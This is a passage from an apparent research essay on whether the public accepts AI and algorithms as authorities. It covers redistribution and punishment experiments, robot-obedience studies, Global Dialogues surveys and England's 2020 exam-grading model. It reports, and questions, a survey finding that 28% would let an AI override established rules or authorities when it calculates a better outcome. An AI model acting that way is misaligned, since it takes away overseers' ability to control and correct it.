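An experiment on traffic enforcement helps explain some of these preferences. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, started from the theory that citizens view a public service more favourably when its staff share their background. According to *Humans or Machines*, an early version of the study, participants read a mock local news story about an intersection where drivers kept running the red light and causing accidents. The city could use a police officer or an automatic camera to catch them. When a picture suggested that Black residents were underrepresented in the police force, Black participants preferred the camera.

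The picture gave them a reason to distrust the police but no new information about the camera. Their preference therefore shows how the camera compared with that police force. Suppose a driver rates the officer's legitimacy two out of seven and the camera's three. She would choose the camera every time, although she thinks neither is legitimate. If the city then hired officers she trusted, she might prefer them without thinking any worse of the camera.

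In the police case of the Max Planck experiment, participants rated an algorithm and an officer about equally fair when they ordered body searches, at 4.50 and 4.51. The gap between human and algorithm in the school and refugee cases disappeared here because participants thought the police officer was much less fair than the school board or the immigration officer, not because they were more comfortable with machines in policing. The algorithm scored slightly lower in the police case than in the other two.

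Such comparisons still matter politically. If a city has to choose between a biased police force and a camera, residents have good reason to want the camera, and their support for it is sincere. Bad treatment by human authorities may win more support for automation than any evidence that machines make good decisions. But distrust of human authorities is not always enough to make people support automation, as the low opinion of EU politicians showed. A red-light camera records a clear violation of a rule that every driver knows, whereas the EU's budget requires someone to decide what matters most. People who think politicians do this badly may still not want a machine to do it.

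Researchers could offer people more options to find out whether they endorse a machine or only prefer it to something worse. Drivers could choose between a traffic camera, the current police, a police force that looks like their community, and no enforcement at all. Researchers could also ask whether a driver caught by the camera should have to pay the fine and whether she should be able to contest it. Someone who picks the camera over the current police but insists on a right of appeal has not accepted the machine's authority without due process.

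## Experiments in which the machine's decision binds the participant

People who read about John Smith lose nothing when he goes to jail. Economists usually give participants something of their own to lose, so that they have a reason to choose what they really want. In their experiments on AI, a participant might earn a few euros and then have an algorithm give some of the money to a stranger. The stakes are much lower than in a bail case, but the decision is final, and participants usually get no hearing, reasons or appeal.

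### Choosing who divides the money

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) studied 192 people, nearly all students in Germany, who completed three tasks to earn tokens. They could win 100 tokens in a coin toss (luck), earn up to 200 by counting the zeros in two grids under a time limit (effort), and earn 100 by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). Participants learned only at the end how many cents each kind of token was worth, so they had to take all three seriously.

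The researchers then put participants in pairs and showed them what both had earned. A human or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens, and each participant said which they wanted. If the pair disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted.

The human was a stranger who had nothing to gain and was told only to "make a fair decision". The algorithm copied the answers of 506 people in Britain and Germany who had said how they would divide such earnings. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other had earned none, 76% of those surveyed left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%. Participants knew that the algorithm relied on a survey, but not how it worked.

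Chugunova and Luhan expected people to prefer the human decision-maker unless they feared favouritism. To create that fear, they had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings, because even a shared taste in paintings can lead people to favour each other. Some participants never learned anyone else's choice. Others knew which painting their partner and the decision-maker had picked, and that the decision-maker had the same information.

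Participants chose the algorithm 63.25% of the time when the paintings were secret and 63.89% of the time when they were not. Those who shared the decision-maker's taste when their partner did not might have expected a favour, but they still chose the algorithm 63.41% of the time. Fear of bias therefore doesn't explain the preference. Participants did notice the risk of bias, since those who knew about the paintings later rated the decisions about a third of a point lower on seven-point scales.

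### Less content with the algorithm

Each participant did this with six partners, then learned all six results and rated how happy they were with each and how fair it was. The table shows how much individual features of a decision changed the ratings when the others were held constant.

| Feature of the decision | Satisfaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A human made it | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| The participant lost tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.90 |
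| It fitted no fairness principle | −0.78 | −1.38 |
| The participant had chosen this kind of decision-maker | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |

Most people chose the algorithm, but they liked the human's decisions slightly better. The difference in satisfaction is more reliable than the difference in fairness, which was only marginally significant here and disappeared when Chugunova and Luhan included people who had been given no choice of decision-maker.

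Participants most disliked decisions that fitted no fairness principle. An egalitarian would split all the tokens equally, a libertarian would leave them alone, and a meritocrat would split only the winnings from luck. A decision that split the tokens earned by counting zeros but let someone keep a coin-toss prize would fit none of these principles. Participants disliked such decisions about equally whoever made them, but they did not mark a decision down for following a principle other than their own. They seem to have wanted an authority to follow some recognisable principle, even one they disagreed with.

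The algorithm dealt with each kind of token separately, so 13% of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. Chugunova and Luhan expect people to be happier with a more consistent algorithm. That is likely, but the human's lead of a quarter of a point is already adjusted for the inconsistent decisions, so some of that lead might remain.

People chose one authority but were happier with another, which is understandable because they chose before they knew the result and could only guess which decision-maker would treat them better. Research on human authorities has found the same shift, with people choosing a procedure for its likely result and later judging it by how it treated them. As with the traffic camera, people can prefer one decision-maker to another without thinking it has a right to decide.

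Participants were no more content when they got the decision-maker they had asked for. They were also no more content than a further 134 people whom the researchers gave no choice. These results differ from earlier research, which had suggested that people like rules and institutions more when they have chosen them. If they apply more widely, a town that voted for the bail algorithm could not assume that defendants would resent it less as a result.

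It is also unclear why participants chose the algorithm. It represented the opinions of several hundred people, while the human was one stranger, so some may have preferred a crowd's idea of fairness to an individual's. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that people were avoiding the risk of relying on one person, because those who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm. But people who are comfortable with risk can still distrust a stranger's sense of fairness.

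A language model would have moral views that did not come from a survey. Engel reports that he and his colleagues tested four models on three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save five. In two of them, Claude was very reluctant to make the sacrifice, while the other three models were quite willing. Someone who chose "an AI" to divide their earnings might therefore care a great deal which model it was.

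### The power to make an exception

In early 2020, Johanna Jauernig, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz found the opposite preference. In their experiments, pairs of students earned ten cents for every slider they moved to the exact middle of its track. The computer then doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen student in each pair, which gave the pair a windfall. A separate group, the deciders, had each picked one of six rules for dividing the money, and the computer had selected one of their choices at random.

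The workers could choose whether a computer or a person would apply the winning rule, but they didn't know which rule had won. The computer would always follow the rule, while the person would see how much each worker had earned and could then switch to another rule. Stating a preference cost ten cents, so workers who didn't care could save their money.

The decider could change the rule freely in the first experiment, but would lose a ten-euro payment for changing it in the second.

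| What the workers did | Decider free to change the rule | Decider who would lose ten euros |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the human | 55% | 14% |
| Paid for the computer | 18% | 19% |
| Paid for neither | 27% | 67% |

Workers wanted a human who could make an exception. When the human had good reason to follow the rule, most workers wouldn't pay even ten cents to choose between the human and the computer. This fits earlier signs that people are satisfied as long as a human could step in.

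The workers may have overestimated what they were buying. Only four of the twenty deciders who could freely change the rule did so. All four went back to the rule they had originally wanted, and none seems to have been showing mercy to a particular worker. In the first experiment, workers who ended up with a human had moved 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 for those who got the computer. Weak workers may have hoped for leniency, or the prospect of leniency may have made people work less hard.

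Each experiment had only about sixty workers, but they suggest why people might choose an algorithm in one study and a human in another. In Chugunova and Luhan's study, the human decision-maker had no rule to relax, and the algorithm drew on many people's judgement. The computer in the slider experiments had no judgement, so choosing it meant giving up any chance of an exception.

### Choosing who punishes

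Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, came closer to a coercive decision by letting people who broke a rule choose who would punish them. In each group of five, four participants received 200 points each and decided how many to contribute to a shared project. Every point contributed gave each of the four half a point, so contributions benefited the group, but each person earned more by keeping their points. The rule was to contribute everything, and anyone who held points back paid a penalty.

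Rule-breakers could choose whether the computer or the fifth member of the group, an observer, imposed the penalty. In one version, both had to use the same fixed scale. In another, there were two scales, and someone who had contributed nothing would lose either 195 or 250 points depending on the scale. The computer picked a scale at random, while the observer could choose. In a third version, participants knew only that they would lose some points.

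Rule-breakers preferred the algorithm, which picked the penalty scale at random, when they had broken the rule badly and did not know how severe the penalty would be. One likely reason is that they expected a human observer to be angry and choose the harsher scale, so a random draw gave them better odds. They can't have been deferring to the computer's wisdom, because its choice was random.

Participants generally rated penalties from the human and the computer as equally fair, but the milder penalty seemed fairer when a human observer chose it than when the computer picked it at random. People apparently appreciate leniency more when someone could have been harsh and decided not to be. A bail algorithm that released more defendants might therefore earn less gratitude than a magistrate who released the same people.

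The observers were reluctant to hand the punishment over to the computer, but less so when they could not choose its size. Officials might likewise resist an algorithm that takes away real choices but welcome one that takes over a routine calculation.

A human's discretion can also count against a verdict. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes experiments in which a human manager or an AI judged someone's refusal to help a person who had behaved badly. The paper suggests that a manager who approved of the refusal may have seemed to endorse retaliation, whereas the same verdict from an AI may have seemed more like applying a rule. The experiments did not measure what participants inferred, so this is only a possible explanation.

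### Better odds and a chance to look first

None of these algorithms was much better than a human at its task, but Gabi Schaap and colleagues told people that one was. According to AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023), more than 1,000 participants considered scenarios about online dating and buying shares. On average, they were much more likely to choose an algorithm when they read that it had a better chance of success. They were also more willing to let it invest if they could see its choices before it spent the money.

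Schaap concludes that people weigh benefits and drawbacks, and predicts that they will choose algorithms more often as algorithms improve. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the prediction is plausible for decisions people make for their own benefit. An investor makes money if the algorithm is right, but the man in the bail case gains nothing from an accurate forecast that he will flee.

The participants' wish to see the investments first is more relevant to due process, because reviewing a decision before it takes effect gives people a chance to catch mistakes, which is part of what notice and a hearing provide. Participants valued both good odds and some control, so their choices don't suggest that people would happily give up all control for better odds.

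### Robots that give orders

Another group of experiments measures whether people do what a machine tells them. Many of these are modeled on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's research in the 1960s. Milgram's volunteers thought they were helping with a study of learning, and an experimenter told them to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor, but many volunteers went on to levels they believed were dangerous.

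In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a robot give the orders to 20 people and a professor give them to another 20. For ethical reasons they used a milder procedure that ended at the tenth button, marked 150 volts. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 90% of each group pressed all ten buttons. The two people who disobeyed the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who disobeyed the robot both stopped at the eighth.

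The similarity is striking, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Even if only 13 of the 20 people had obeyed the robot, compared with 18 for the professor, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Robots have done worse than humans at making people continue with boring work. In a 2013 study, Cormier and colleagues asked people to rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew from ten to thousands. When participants wanted to stop, a human or a small humanoid robot urged them to carry on. Of those working for the human, 86% lasted the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those working for the robot. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues more recently found a smaller gap, with 75% obeying a human and 63% obeying a robot. People also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot.

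*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) reports a similar result for the difficult task of finding military vehicles in blurry radar images. When participants asked to stop, a coach told them to keep practising. Civilians went on for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 minutes with a robot. Military cadets, who are used to a strict chain of command, also gave up much sooner with a robot. Making the robot look more human had little effect.

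People may find it more awkward to disappoint a person sitting beside them than a robot. If so, some of the extra obedience to humans was politeness, and we can learn little from it about who has a right to give orders.

### Whose authority people obeyed

The robot in the shock experiment gave only orders that the researchers had written. A university had recruited the participants and put the robot in charge, so they could reasonably assume that scientists had approved the procedure and would step in if someone was in danger. They may therefore have been obeying the university rather than the robot.

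Obedience in Milgram's own experiments varied widely with the setting, from 0% to 92.5% according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, depending on factors such as whether the experimenter was present and which institution seemed to be behind the study. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue that the volunteers obeyed because they identified with science, which the experimenter represented. Critics reply that this does not match what the volunteers said about their experience. If Reicher and Haslam are right, a robot running a university experiment could represent science about as well as a professor could.

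A robot that presents itself as an authority may even lose influence. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Pepper was less persuasive as an authority figure than as a helpful peer. Persuading people is different from commanding them, but the result does not support the idea that machines naturally seem authoritative.

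In another experiment, Agrawal and Williams had a robot guard a building's exit. About 60% of people followed its instructions without knowing whether it had any authority. They might have trusted the robot itself, or assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there. People who obeyed also thought the robot was less aggressive than people who refused did, so they probably didn't obey mainly out of fear.

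Outside the laboratory, too, many people might obey a bail algorithm because they respect the court that installed it, so the algorithm could lose its authority if the judges lost theirs.

Compliance in the laboratory is therefore a poor measure of perceived legitimacy. A person who pressed all ten buttons may have thought neither the robot nor the professor had any right to give the order, but felt too embarrassed to leave. Someone who stopped at the eighth may have accepted the experimenter's general right to run the study and refused only because they didn't want to hurt anyone. Researchers could learn more by having the professor announce halfway through that the robot was no longer in charge. Anyone who kept obeying it would show some deference to the robot itself.

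### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) removed the social pressure in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*. Their 977 American participants worked alone online. Each saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus sign, which happened after 12 seconds, so anyone who obeyed lost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

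Some participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, while others read that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. With just under 500 people in each group, the true rates are unlikely to differ by much more than six percentage points.

This is better evidence of willing obedience to an AI than the robot studies provide, because participants gave up money with nobody watching. Suri and colleagues reason that people must have obeyed out of respect for rules in general, or because they thought others obeyed or would disapprove of anyone who didn't. Participants' beliefs about what others did and approved of were also much the same whether ChatGPT or a person set the rule. In both cases, those who felt closer to the rule-setter were more inclined to act on these beliefs.

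However, participants obeyed an anonymous website user as often as they obeyed ChatGPT, though they had no reason to think this stranger was wise or had a right to command them. In earlier experiments with the same task, about 58% obeyed a rule set by the researchers. Many people seem to follow a rule simply because there is one. They apparently don't mind that an AI made it, but they might have obeyed just as often if they had thought the AI was foolish. Researchers could test this by giving the rule a purpose and varying what participants know about the rule-setter's past decisions.

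People may follow an AI's rule and still dislike dealing with an AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had people play two-player games for money and found that they became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. They did not react badly when they were unsure whether they faced a human or a machine. Yet participants often handed their own decisions to ChatGPT, especially when the other player would not be told. An official might similarly be tempted to let an AI decide people's cases without telling them.

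Reactions to an AI in charge can also depend on details unrelated to its judgement. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) studied teams whose manager, a human or an AI, gave a £0.50 bonus to the player it considered best. The researchers presented some AI managers as trained only on data from women and others only on data from men. As the title indicates, participants' gender bias towards human managers extended to the AI ones.

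*Endogenous AI-tocracy*, a registered experiment, would have members of small groups contribute tokens to a common fund over 20 rounds and vote on whether an AI should score their contributions. In one version the scores would only provide information, and in the other they would come with punishment. If people voted for the scores but against the punishment, they would be accepting the AI's judgement but not its authority.

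## Surveys on handing decisions to AI

Laboratory experiments usually involve a few hundred people in one country. Opinion surveys can cover many more, and some of their results suggest that much of the public would already prefer AI to its politicians. The most widely quoted results come from the Global Dialogues, held online by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public opinion on AI for companies and governments. Each round has about 1,000 participants from some 55 to 70 countries, who answer questions and read and vote on one another's opinions.

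### What the Global Dialogues asked

Three of the Collective Intelligence Project's results sound like support for rule by AI. About 37% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of its work in 2025, reports that 28% would want an AI to "override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome".

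*Democracy and AI* reports that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives, but that figure is unreliable as stated. The project's other publications put agreement at 37% or 38%, and the 58% seems to come from a fourth-round question about trust. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same two figures and calls the comparison "apples-to-oranges".

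| What participants considered | Round and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether their chatbot acts in their best interests | Round 4, May 2025, about 1,050 people | 58% trust it |
| Whether elected officials act in their best interests | The same | 28% trust them |
| Whether AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives | Rounds 3, 4 and 6, March to August 2025, 3,076 people | 38% agree |
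| The same comparison with elected representatives | Round 9, 1,103 people | 36.6% agree |
| Whether an AI should override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome | 2025, round and sample not stated | 28% agree |

Two separate ratings aren't enough to tell how many people trust chatbots more than politicians. Some of the 58% may trust their representatives just as much, and some of the others may distrust both but distrust politicians more. The ratings imply only that at least 30% trusted their chatbot and did not trust elected officials. The 58% is also the highest of several published figures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combined three rounds and found that 50% trusted their chatbot.

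Someone who trusts a chatbot she chose and can close may not necessarily trust an algorithm that a court uses. People also seem to distinguish a chatbot from the organisation behind it. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 56.6% trusted AI chatbots but only 34.6% trusted AI companies. A system that jailed people would have an organisation behind it too, so trust in AI companies may be the better guide to how people would regard it.

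Commentators have also exaggerated the finding that 37% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says that "the global public" consistently reported this view. Schmidt and Sorota's *New York Times* opinion essay, *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, argues against government by algorithm but likewise says that "people believed" chatbots could decide better.

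The share also hasn't grown as AI has improved. Agreement rose slightly with each of the project's rounds up to August 2025, but the figure in the ninth round was no higher than before. Each round had different participants, so a change of two or three points could be chance. Still, if these answers mainly reflected how capable people thought AI was, agreement should have risen noticeably as the systems became much stronger.

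The statement about overriding rules is the most relevant to AI authority, because it sets an AI's judgement against the rules meant to restrain it. Someone who agrees with it might be willing to let an AI ignore a defendant's right to a hearing. But they might equally be imagining a navigation system that sends an ambulance through a red light. The statement leaves out who would be affected, whether those people could object, and whether the calculation would be right. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. Researchers could correct for this by instead asking half of the participants whether they agree that an AI should follow the rules even when it calculates that breaking them would lead to a better outcome.

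Another reason for caution is that the 28% result appears in the same short list as the misplaced 58% and equals the share who trusted elected officials in round 4. The match may be a coincidence, but anyone who wants to rely on the figure should first check it against the project's public dataset.

### Who answered

The Collective Intelligence Project has described its participants as "a representative sample of the globe", and its staff called the sixth round a "stratified representative sample" in a reply to a reader. Hadfield and Konya (2026) tested this description in *The Global Representativeness Index* by comparing participants in seven rounds with the world's population.

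Their index divides the population into groups and compares each group's share of the sample (*p*) with its share of the population (*q*):

index = 1 − ½ × the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all groups

If a sample is 60% women and the population is 50% women, a tenth of the sample would have to be men instead for the two to match, so the score is 0.9. The Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent. But when Hadfield and Konya grouped people by country, gender and age together, the average was only 0.34, so about two-thirds of the sample would have to come from different groups.

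That score is not as bad as it sounds, because even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79 when there are thousands of groups to represent. Large traditional surveys that cover fewer countries score below 0.22 on the same measure. Researchers can also give more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise and can't help where a group has no participants.

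A more serious problem for research on AI authority is that the index is based only on demographics. Participants in the ninth round came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They needed reliable internet access, and 67% were under 35. People like this probably use AI more than their neighbours and may be more comfortable with it, so the true global figure could well be below 37%. The Collective Intelligence Project itself says the ninth-round survey is "not a nationally representative opinion poll".

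Better samples are becoming available. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has added questions about AI in the public sector to its 2025 survey of trust in government, part of a project that covers 42 countries. But even in a good sample, people may not answer candidly if they are wary of criticising their rulers, which is one difficulty with surveys that find wide approval of China's social credit systems.

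### An algorithm in parliament

In 2019, before chatbots were common, IE University in Spain surveyed people in several European countries and found that one in four favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Yet 70% of respondents also thought that digital transformation needed to be controlled to avoid harm to society. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that two scholars, Calvo and García-Marzá, called this combination a paradox.

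Both answers make sense if people imagined an AI under human control. Someone might be happy for an AI to plan the railways as long as a minister could overrule it. The question about running the country did not mention ministers, courts or voters, so respondents had to guess whether the AI would answer to anybody.

In 2021, IE University reported that 51% of Europeans favoured reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Majorities in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany were opposed. The question was different from the one asked two years earlier, so the results don't show that support for AI had doubled. An algorithm with a few seats can be outvoted, whereas one that makes important decisions about the country may make them alone.

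The 2021 question also combined a proposal to cut the number of politicians with a proposal to give their seats to an algorithm. Many people would like fewer politicians, whatever happens to the empty seats. In a September 2020 referendum, about 70% of Italian voters approved a plan, unrelated to AI, to cut their parliament by more than a third. Survey respondents who wanted only the cut had no way to say so. The question also didn't specify who would program the algorithm, what goals it would have, or how the public could remove it.

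Support is higher when politicians clearly keep most of the power. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants approved of giving politicians 75% of the weight in a decision and AI 25%. This fits the experiments in which people rated hybrid procedures about as highly as purely human ones.

Voters have seldom supported AI in the few real elections where they could. Experiments with virtual politicians in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan attracted more attention from the media than from voters. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" lost support between elections and received only 516 votes in 2022. Such results suggest that approval in a survey can be weak, though they don't prove that voters dislike the idea, since people may avoid a candidate who seems certain to lose.

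### When researchers mention explanations and appeals

None of these questions mentioned due process, and few surveys concern decisions by public officials. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* covers 251 studies of attitudes to AI, only 21 of which are about public administration. The largest group is about AI in general, and respondents who like AI in general may be thinking of uses such as translation software.

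In late 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 adults in Britain. They told respondents that it is not always possible to explain how an AI system reached a decision, and asked them to weigh accuracy against explanation. Only 10% said that making the most accurate decision was more important than giving an explanation. About half wanted an explanation, always or in some situations, even if this made decisions less accurate. Another 31% said humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

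This evidence is unusually relevant because respondents had to choose between accuracy and an explanation. Anyone who thought accuracy could fully replace reasons should have chosen the first answer, but nine in ten did not. However, respondents didn't know how much less accurate the explainable system would be. Someone might accept a few more mistakes in exchange for reasons but change her mind if the explainable system jailed twice as many innocent people. Most respondents had also never used a modern chatbot, since ChatGPT came out during that survey.

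The two institutes ran another survey after chatbots had become familiar. Published in 2025, it found that people's interest in safeguards had not fallen. This time 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%, and around two-thirds said the same about procedures for appealing against an AI's decisions.

However, people who say an appeal would make them more comfortable might still accept a decision without one, just as most drivers would feel more comfortable with better airbags but still drive the car they have. Respondents to this kind of survey also give up nothing by favoring a safeguard, so they have little reason to turn one down. The 2022 question is better evidence because it included a trade-off for getting an explanation, though a vague one.

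Surveys about courts find more resistance. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) studied 488 Germans' views of AI that gives legal advice or settles disputes in place of a judge. It cites a representative German survey by Brauner and colleagues in which people assessed 71 possible uses of AI and regarded deciding legal cases as very risky, with only limited benefits for society. It also cites representative German and Dutch surveys that found low approval of AI in the legal system. Dutch participants had rated automated decisions as more useful than experts' decisions in important judicial matters, so people may think a machine would be useful in court and still not want to take the risk.

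Polls from autumn 2026 had similar but less specific results. *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* (Hale, 2026) describes a report which found that the public wants more insight into how governments use AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten American adults think their government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Human control could mean a judge who reviews every bail decision, or only an engineer who can switch the system off. A supporter of the bail algorithm could agree with that priority, as long as the algorithm did what the legislature had designed it to do.

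### Who says yes

One explanation for the support that does exist predates modern AI. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many people do not want a bigger say in government. They dislike political argument, suspect politicians of serving themselves, and would happily leave decisions to people who have nothing to gain from them. The title compares the government they want to a stealth aircraft, which is there but hard to see.

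An AI system looks well suited to this job because it has no career to protect, no donors and no relatives who need contracts. In the book's 1998 national survey, 31% of Americans agreed that government would run better if decisions were left to unelected, independent experts. That is not far below the 37% who now think AI would make better decisions than their representatives. The two surveys differ too much for a close comparison, but some of today's apparent faith in AI may be the same dissatisfaction with politicians that people expressed in the 1990s.

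Such people might still want to keep the right to appeal. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse thought people want democratic procedures to exist without having to use them, so that they can step in if their rulers start to abuse their power. A woman who has never been to a council meeting may still be angry if the council abolishes meetings. Similarly, she might be content for years to have an algorithm handle bail, and object only when she learned that nobody could challenge its decisions.

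In a German survey published in 2022, the political scientist Pascal König asked people what they understood by democracy and how far they would accept AI in government at different levels of decision-making. They were sceptical overall. People with a technocratic idea of democracy, who think experts should govern, were no more supportive than others, although they should have been the most supportive if a desire for disinterested experts explained support for AI. Those most committed to liberal democracy, with its rights and limits on power, were less supportive of AI, but only in high-level politics.

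Support for AI in political decisions was higher among people with a less demanding idea of democracy, who thought any system was fine if it gave people what they wanted. König also found that populists tended to oppose AI in these decisions, perhaps because they want ordinary people to rule and see AI as another tool of the elite. So distrust of the political elite doesn't necessarily lead to support for AI.

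König's results help in interpreting the Global Dialogues. A person who cares only whether government delivers good results may say yes to AI because she expects it to deliver them. Her support resembles outcome favourability more than a belief in the AI's right to rule, and she might withdraw it the first time the system decided against her. However, König's survey covered one country, and its correlations do not show which attitudes cause the others.

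People may also turn to AI because they feel ignored. In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, 48.7% said that a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. In a 2024 OECD survey, 69% of people who felt they had a say in what their government did had high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. The political scientist Michael Neblo and colleagues made a related objection to *Stealth Democracy* in 2010. They found that many people who seemed uninterested in politics were willing to take part in discussions with their representatives, and argued that these people stayed away from ordinary politics because they thought it was corrupt or pointless.

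If Neblo and colleagues are right, a preference for AI over politicians could mean that people want more procedural accountability. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* similarly suggests that people are "not necessarily handing over moral authority to machines" but responding to whatever seems reliable and responsive. In the sixth round, participants in Asia trusted AI companies more and government less, while Europeans trusted public institutions more and technology companies less.

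The answers therefore depend heavily on which humans the AI is compared with. Across the Global Dialogues, respondents trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots, and put elected representatives and civil servants near the bottom. Far fewer than 37% might have agreed if asked whether AI would make better decisions than their family doctor. The bail algorithm would replace a magistrate, and none of the Global Dialogues figures compares AI with magistrates.

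### From better decisions to decisions without appeal

Suppose the man's neighbour agrees that AI would make better decisions for her than her member of parliament. To support his detention without a hearing, she must also believe that AI would judge better than a magistrate, that it should decide rather than advise, that its decision should bind people who disagree, and that nobody should be able to appeal. She could reject any of these claims without contradicting her first answer.

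The ninth round of the Global Dialogues gives some idea of how many people stop, because the same survey included several of these questions.

| What participants said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| They would prefer an AI that quickly applies existing rules to a longer in-person meeting | 33.0% |
| They would most like an AI to make community decisions for them | 3.7% |
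| They would most like a human to make community decisions for them | 8.4% |
| They would most like to decide with an AI that helps them understand the issues | 49.7% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it is more accurate than humans | 65.8% |
| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it is more accurate than humans | 70.6% |

Only 3.7% chose to have an AI make community decisions for them. Even if all of them also thought AI would do better than elected representatives, about nine-tenths of the people who thought so preferred a different arrangement. This is strong evidence against treating the belief that AI would do better as support for AI rule.

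Most participants wanted to decide for themselves. Fewer than one in ten wanted even a human to decide for them, so they were not especially hostile to AI here. This seems to contradict *Stealth Democracy*, although telling a researcher that you would study the issues is much easier than doing it every week.

A third of respondents preferred a quick answer from an AI to a longer meeting, which is the best evidence in this round that people would trade procedure for something else. They were willing to give up the chance to speak at a meeting, but they wanted speed in return, not wisdom, and the AI would be applying existing rules. The share who accepted a decision by AI was almost nine times as high in this question as in the one about community decisions, which shows how much depends on the alternatives. The alternative here was a long meeting, which is less appealing than the one in the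 community question, making up your own mind with good advice.

The question about criminal sentences most closely matches the bail case, because it involves coercion and respondents had to assume that the AI is more accurate. More than 70% still said that AI should never decide sentences. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of those who thought AI would decide better than politicians would never let it sentence anyone, and the real proportion is probably much higher. The remaining 29% did not necessarily support sentencing by AI without appeal. Some may have wanted a judge to approve each sentence, or to limit the AI to minor crimes.

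At least 45% of participants in every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should make the decision because "we humans are the ones affected", while the AI is "not affected at all". This objection would still apply even if the AI had a better track record. Similarly, people found robot preachers less credible because the robots had given nothing up for their faith.

These results are hard to reconcile with the courtroom experiments. Americans were divided over the fairness of an accurate algorithm that refused bail without a hearing, whereas most participants in the Global Dialogues ruled out sentencing by AI altogether. The samples and the questions differ, and a sentence is a more serious matter than bail. The experiments also described an algorithm that already made these decisions, while the survey question was about what an AI should ever be allowed to do. People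 often judge an existing arrangement more kindly than a proposed one. A legislature that proposed the bail algorithm might therefore meet fierce opposition, even if residents of a town that had used one for ten years would rarely complain.

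## How the public responded to automated decisions in use

Governments have already let automated systems make decisions about millions of people, few of whom had any choice. Their reactions are harder to interpret than experimental results because nobody randomly varied the systems' accuracy or the chance to appeal. But people really did lose university places, owe money or pay fines because of these decisions, and some responded by going to court, protesting or voting.

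### England's exam grades

In 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The most important were A-levels, which largely determine where English 18-year-olds go to university. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be generous, so it used a statistical model to set most of the final grades.

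The model started from the grades of a school's past students in the subject. It adjusted them for the new students' previous exam results and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Suppose a tenth of a school's past chemistry students got an A, and this year's twenty had similar previous exam results. The top two would get an A, and the third would get a B at best, even if she was good enough for an A. In very small classes the model relied on teachers' estimates, which helped private schools because they have more small classes.

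Students could not appeal on the grounds that they deserved better. A school could appeal if, for example, its students were unusually able that year and its past results were therefore a poor guide, according to *A-Levels 2020* (2020) by the higher education think tank HEPI. HEPI wanted appeals to cover any grade that seemed unfair, as long as there was convincing evidence. Two days after students got their results on 13 August, Ofqual published rules for using mock exams in appeals and then withdrew them, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament.

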